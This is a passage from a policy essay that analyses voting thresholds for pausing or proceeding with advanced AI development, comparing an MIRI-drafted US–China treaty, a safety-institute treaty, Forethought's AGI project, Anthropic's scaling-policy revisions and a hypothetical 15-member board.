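In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers such systems a threat to human survival. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its only members at first would be the US and China.

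The rules depend on the size of a training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal. This limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Runs below 10²² need no approval. Sixteen of the AI chips common in 2025 could do that much work in about a week.

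A run in the middle range proceeds only if both voters approve, so either can pause it by refusing. Of the rules in these proposals, this is the closest to the example board's, but it is much less open to the neutrality objection. With two voters, the rule favors pausing only in a 1–1 tie, which any rule would have to break somehow, and a majority never loses. Other countries have a stronger complaint, because they have no vote on these runs.

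Once a run has started, the advantage can shift to the side that wants it to continue. A technical body may order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, but either government can veto the body's decisions. As drafted, the treaty therefore lets a single government prevent a run from starting or keep one going against the technical body's advice.

The Executive Council can change the treaty's general limits only if all its members agree. This rule creates a status-quo bias, since loosening a limit is as hard as tightening it. But the status quo would include a ban on the largest runs, which either government could preserve indefinitely.

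In an emergency, the director of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A government could withdraw from the arrangement only with a year's notice and after giving up or disabling its large groups of AI chips.

### Safety institutes with no voting rule

A third proposal relies on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which these institutes would evaluate every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

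The recommendations do not specify how many institutes must agree to pause a project. Suppose three of eight institutes find the risk unacceptable. The project pauses if any one institute can order it to, but continues if a pause requires a majority. Both rules fit the proposal, although the first is far more favourable to pausing than the example board.

The burden of proof is also unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies only if they determine that it does pose one. For many models, they will be able to conclude neither. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Requiring the institutes to be convinced of safety might therefore stop nearly every model above the limit, while requiring them to establish danger would let a model proceed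 after an inconclusive test.

| Decision | Who can pause | Who can proceed | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI project: training | The US by vote, perhaps any founder by kill switch | The US | Training continues |
| AGI project: deployment (main proposal) | The US, the other members together, or any four founders | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | The model stays undeployed |
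| US–China treaty: new medium-sized run | Either government | Both governments | The run does not start |
| US–China treaty: medium-sized run under way | The technical body, unless a government vetoes the order | Either government, by vetoing the order | The run continues |
| Safety-institute treaty | The institutes, by an unspecified vote | Unspecified | Depends on the burden of proof |

The example board most resembles the government-run project described earlier, in which staff could halt training and the board might need a large majority to resume it. It is not a simplified version of that project or of any other proposal here, because none of them sets separate thresholds for pausing and proceeding on a board with many equal members.

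### Companies that can stop themselves

OpenAI decided on its own to pause training and not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes stop, but they are not evidence about how a board would behave if it needed fewer votes to pause than to deploy.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, were closer to a rule that favoured pausing. They committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not its competitors did the same, which could have required a pause.

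Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment in February. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It has also made some commitments that depend on other developers doing the same.

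A further reason was Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, such a declaration could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. The same problem would arise on the example board if the project's managers decided which test results its members saw, because the people the rule was meant to restrain could then keep it from being applied.

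The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, accepts that people could easily have read the earlier policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic says it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the argument about competitors and adds that the situation Anthropic fears has not yet arisen.

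The rewrite made the policy more even-handed between pausing and proceeding, since the company can now choose either. But it is neutral only because the company alone decides. People whom a release might harm have no more say than before, and they have lost a promise that favoured them.

### Six members against nine

Suppose six of the example board's 15 members always vote to pause and the other nine always vote to proceed. The six always win, because a pause needs only five votes. Under a simple majority rule the nine would always win instead, and test results could not change the outcome under either rule.

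The board could set its threshold for proceeding anywhere from 1 to 15. With these members, any threshold up to 9 lets the nine proceed every time, and any higher threshold lets the six pause every time.

Rae's argument fails here because it assumes that a member does not know which side she will be on, and these members do. The six lose every vote under simple majority, and the nine lose every vote on the example board. Simple majority still produces fewer losers per vote, six instead of nine, but that gives the six no reason to accept it if they always lose.

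Voting on the rule doesn't help either, because the board would keep whichever rule it started with. If amending the charter takes a simple majority, the six cannot raise the threshold for proceeding, and if it takes 11 votes, the nine cannot lower it. Barbera and Jackson call both arrangements self-stable.

Real members are seldom this rigid, and a voting record can make them look more rigid than they are. Six people who vote to pause ten models in a row may have seen ten dangerous models. It would be stronger evidence of rigidity if the six voted against a model that had passed every test they asked for in advance, or if the nine voted to release one that had failed those tests.

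### People choose rules for their results

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1980 that people care about rules largely because of the outcomes they expect the rules to produce. He described institutions as "congealed tastes". A group that repeatedly loses under one rule will try to replace it, so disagreements about policy become disagreements about rules. Rules usually take longer to change than policies, however.

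Riker would expect the nine on the divided board to praise majority rule and the six to praise caution. If three of the nine changed their minds about AI, they would probably change their minds about the threshold too. Members would then mostly use the arguments of May, Rae and the option-value theorists to defend positions they already held.

International organisations provide some support for this. Forethought's survey of their voting structures finds that the rules often seem to result from particular negotiations. The permanent members of the UN Security Council insisted on their vetoes, and the other states insisted on a supermajority. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, did not adopt weighted voting and failed to get the US to join.

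The voting rules of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, were an even more obvious compromise. Under its interim agreements, an important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which the US could reach without any Europeans, so the European members could delay a decision but not prevent it. The survey is informal and relies partly on conversations with language models, so its historical details need checking before anyone bases a charter on them.

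This kind of bargaining is explicit in the AI proposals. Forethought gives the US 52 percent partly because the US is unlikely to join otherwise. Scher and colleagues give the US and China control of the council because no agreement would work without them. These are good reasons to expect governments to sign, but they don't show that the thresholds fit the harms from pausing and proceeding.

Riker's argument is limited as an objection because a government may support a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about it. Members also have less reason to choose selfishly when they choose a rule before they know their interests. His argument does mean that critics should examine the reasons for a rule separately from its proposers' motives, and should expect the losing side to keep attacking the rule.

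### How a pause rule could help a rival or a committed minority

The example board's rule could help a rival state even if every member voted honestly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Five sincerely worried members could keep an American-led project paused for longer than that. The rival could draw attention to every alarming test result while it kept working on its own model, and the charter would give the ten members who feared losing the lead no way to end the pause.

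The obvious remedy is to bind the rival as well. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use, so they could detect a forbidden training run but not stop it. In response to the worry about trade secrets, the article says that states can already steal them fairly easily.

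The essay's precedent is nuclear disarmament, in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. That makes the plan credible, but counting warheads is easier than working out which of thousands of experiments would make a model more capable. Inspectors could also be refused access. In the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, a special inspection of a suspected site requires every council member's agreement, so the US or China could block an inspection of its own site. Each country would still have its own intelligence services.

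A committed minority of five board members could turn the rule for pausing into a long-term ban without any help from abroad. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make powerful AI systems safe. A board member who agreed with them would have a principled reason to vote against every powerful new model, however well it did on its tests. Governments may have good reason to adopt a long-term ban, but they should do so by debating and signing it, as Scher and colleagues propose, rather than through appointments to a board.

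### How simple majority could help the leading developers

A simple majority rule treats pausing and proceeding equally, but the distribution of votes may favor proceeding. In Forethought's proposed project, a country's votes and profits both grow with its investment, so the governments with the most influence over training also expect to earn the most from it. The US would have a majority by itself, and it is home to the companies most likely to win the development contract.

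Repeated votes also help people who want to release a model. If the release lets anyone download the weights, it can't be undone, so supporters need to win only one vote, while opponents have to win every time. Suppose a 15-member board votes on the same release once a month for six months, and each member is equally likely to vote either way, independently of other members and earlier votes. The chance that at least one vote succeeds is about 98 percent under simple majority, and about 31 percent if release requires 11 members in favor.

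This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real members mostly keep their opinions from month to month. If they never changed their minds, repeating the vote would not change the result. Still, when votes are repeated, a rule that treats both options equally in each vote can favour an irreversible option. A charter could correct for this by limiting how often members may propose the same release, while still treating both options equally in each vote.

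Not everyone connected with a leading developer necessarily wants to proceed. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of top AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. A company gives up less by supporting such an effort than by voting to stop its own training run, so the endorsements are only modest evidence of how the companies' allies would vote on a board.

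### Three tests for entrenchment

A rule entrenches a preference when it keeps one side winning for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Three questions help identify such a rule.

- Would its supporters accept it with the directions reversed, if the stakes were reversed too?
- Does the size of the bias match a stated ratio of harms?
- Can the members review it by a vote that neither side controls?

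If a defender thinks wrongly proceeding is the worse mistake, a fair test has to change the stakes as well as reverse the directions. Suppose a model could help contain an epidemic and would be very hard to misuse, so that supporters of release had 2.5 times as much to lose as opponents. The earlier loss formula would then set the threshold for proceeding at 5 votes. Accepting that threshold would show that the defender is relying on the difference in harm, while still requiring 11 votes for release would show a preference for pauses themselves.

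People who favour simple majority should also ask whether they would still let the majority win every time if nine members wanted to pause every model and six wanted to proceed. In Forethought's project, the US should ask whether it would accept the same rules if another country held the 52 percent.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues allows some exceptions where the case for pausing is weaker. The technical body may permit larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, or presume that it will approve smaller ones. But each government could veto these exceptions, so the treaty never makes it easier to proceed than to pause.

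None of the proposals states a ratio between the harm of proceeding and the harm of pausing, but some of their voting thresholds imply one. If people on the same side have equal stakes, requiring a two-thirds vote to proceed is right when each opponent would lose about twice as much from proceeding as each supporter would lose from a pause. Forethought instead defends the requirement as a constraint on American power, which would justify making all major decisions difficult, including a decision to withdraw a model.

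With two voters, the same formula makes it best to require both governments to approve a run whenever an opponent would lose even slightly more than a supporter. This condition is much weaker than the one for the example board, so Scher and colleagues could defend their rule for medium-sized runs with a more modest claim. Their stated reason is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They list the downsides of their plan, such as lost benefits from AI and harm to financial markets, but do not estimate their size, so a critic cannot check whether a halt of ten or thirty years is worth it.

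Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes might require developers to show that risks stay below a numerical limit. They base this on nuclear power, where the US regulator's goal is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. Developers would at least know what they had to prove, though such a limit is not a ratio of harms. It would work only if someone could measure an AI model's risk nearly as well as engineers measure a reactor's.

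Review is the hardest question for a divided board. With six members on one side and nine on the other, any threshold for amending the charter gives one side control. At 9 votes or fewer, the nine can change whatever they like. At 10 or more, the six can block any change, so they control the result whenever the existing rule favours them. Only people outside the two sides could provide an independent review.

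Suppose instead that six members always want to pause, six always want to proceed and three are undecided. A review by simple majority then needs 8 of the 15 votes, so each bloc has to persuade two of the three undecided members. If the review needs 11 votes, either bloc can prevent any change. A board that sets a high threshold for releasing models may therefore need a lower one for reviewing that threshold.

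The published proposals do poorly here. Forethought's proposal would require two thirds of the votes to amend the treaty, so the US could block any amendment. However, members would have to replace the first version with permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, all member countries could attend a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the text, and only by consensus. Amendments at the IMF similarly need 85 percent of the votes, which gives the US alone an effective veto, according to Forethought's survey.

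Anthropic reviews its own policy. It published five versions between February and July 2026 and rewrote some of the definitions that determine when stronger safeguards are appropriate. In version 3.0, for instance, a model reached the level of concern for automated research if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. By version 3.4, either the model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress had to double for reasons that plausibly included automation. The later definition may well be better, but Anthropic wrote both for its own models. It recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

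An outside panel could review a board's thresholds if each bloc chose half the panel and the two halves agreed on a chair. The charter would have to specify which rule applies while the panel deliberates. If the old rule stays in force, the bloc it favours has a reason to delay choosing a chair. Having a court or another neutral body appoint the chair after a fixed deadline would remove the advantage of delaying.
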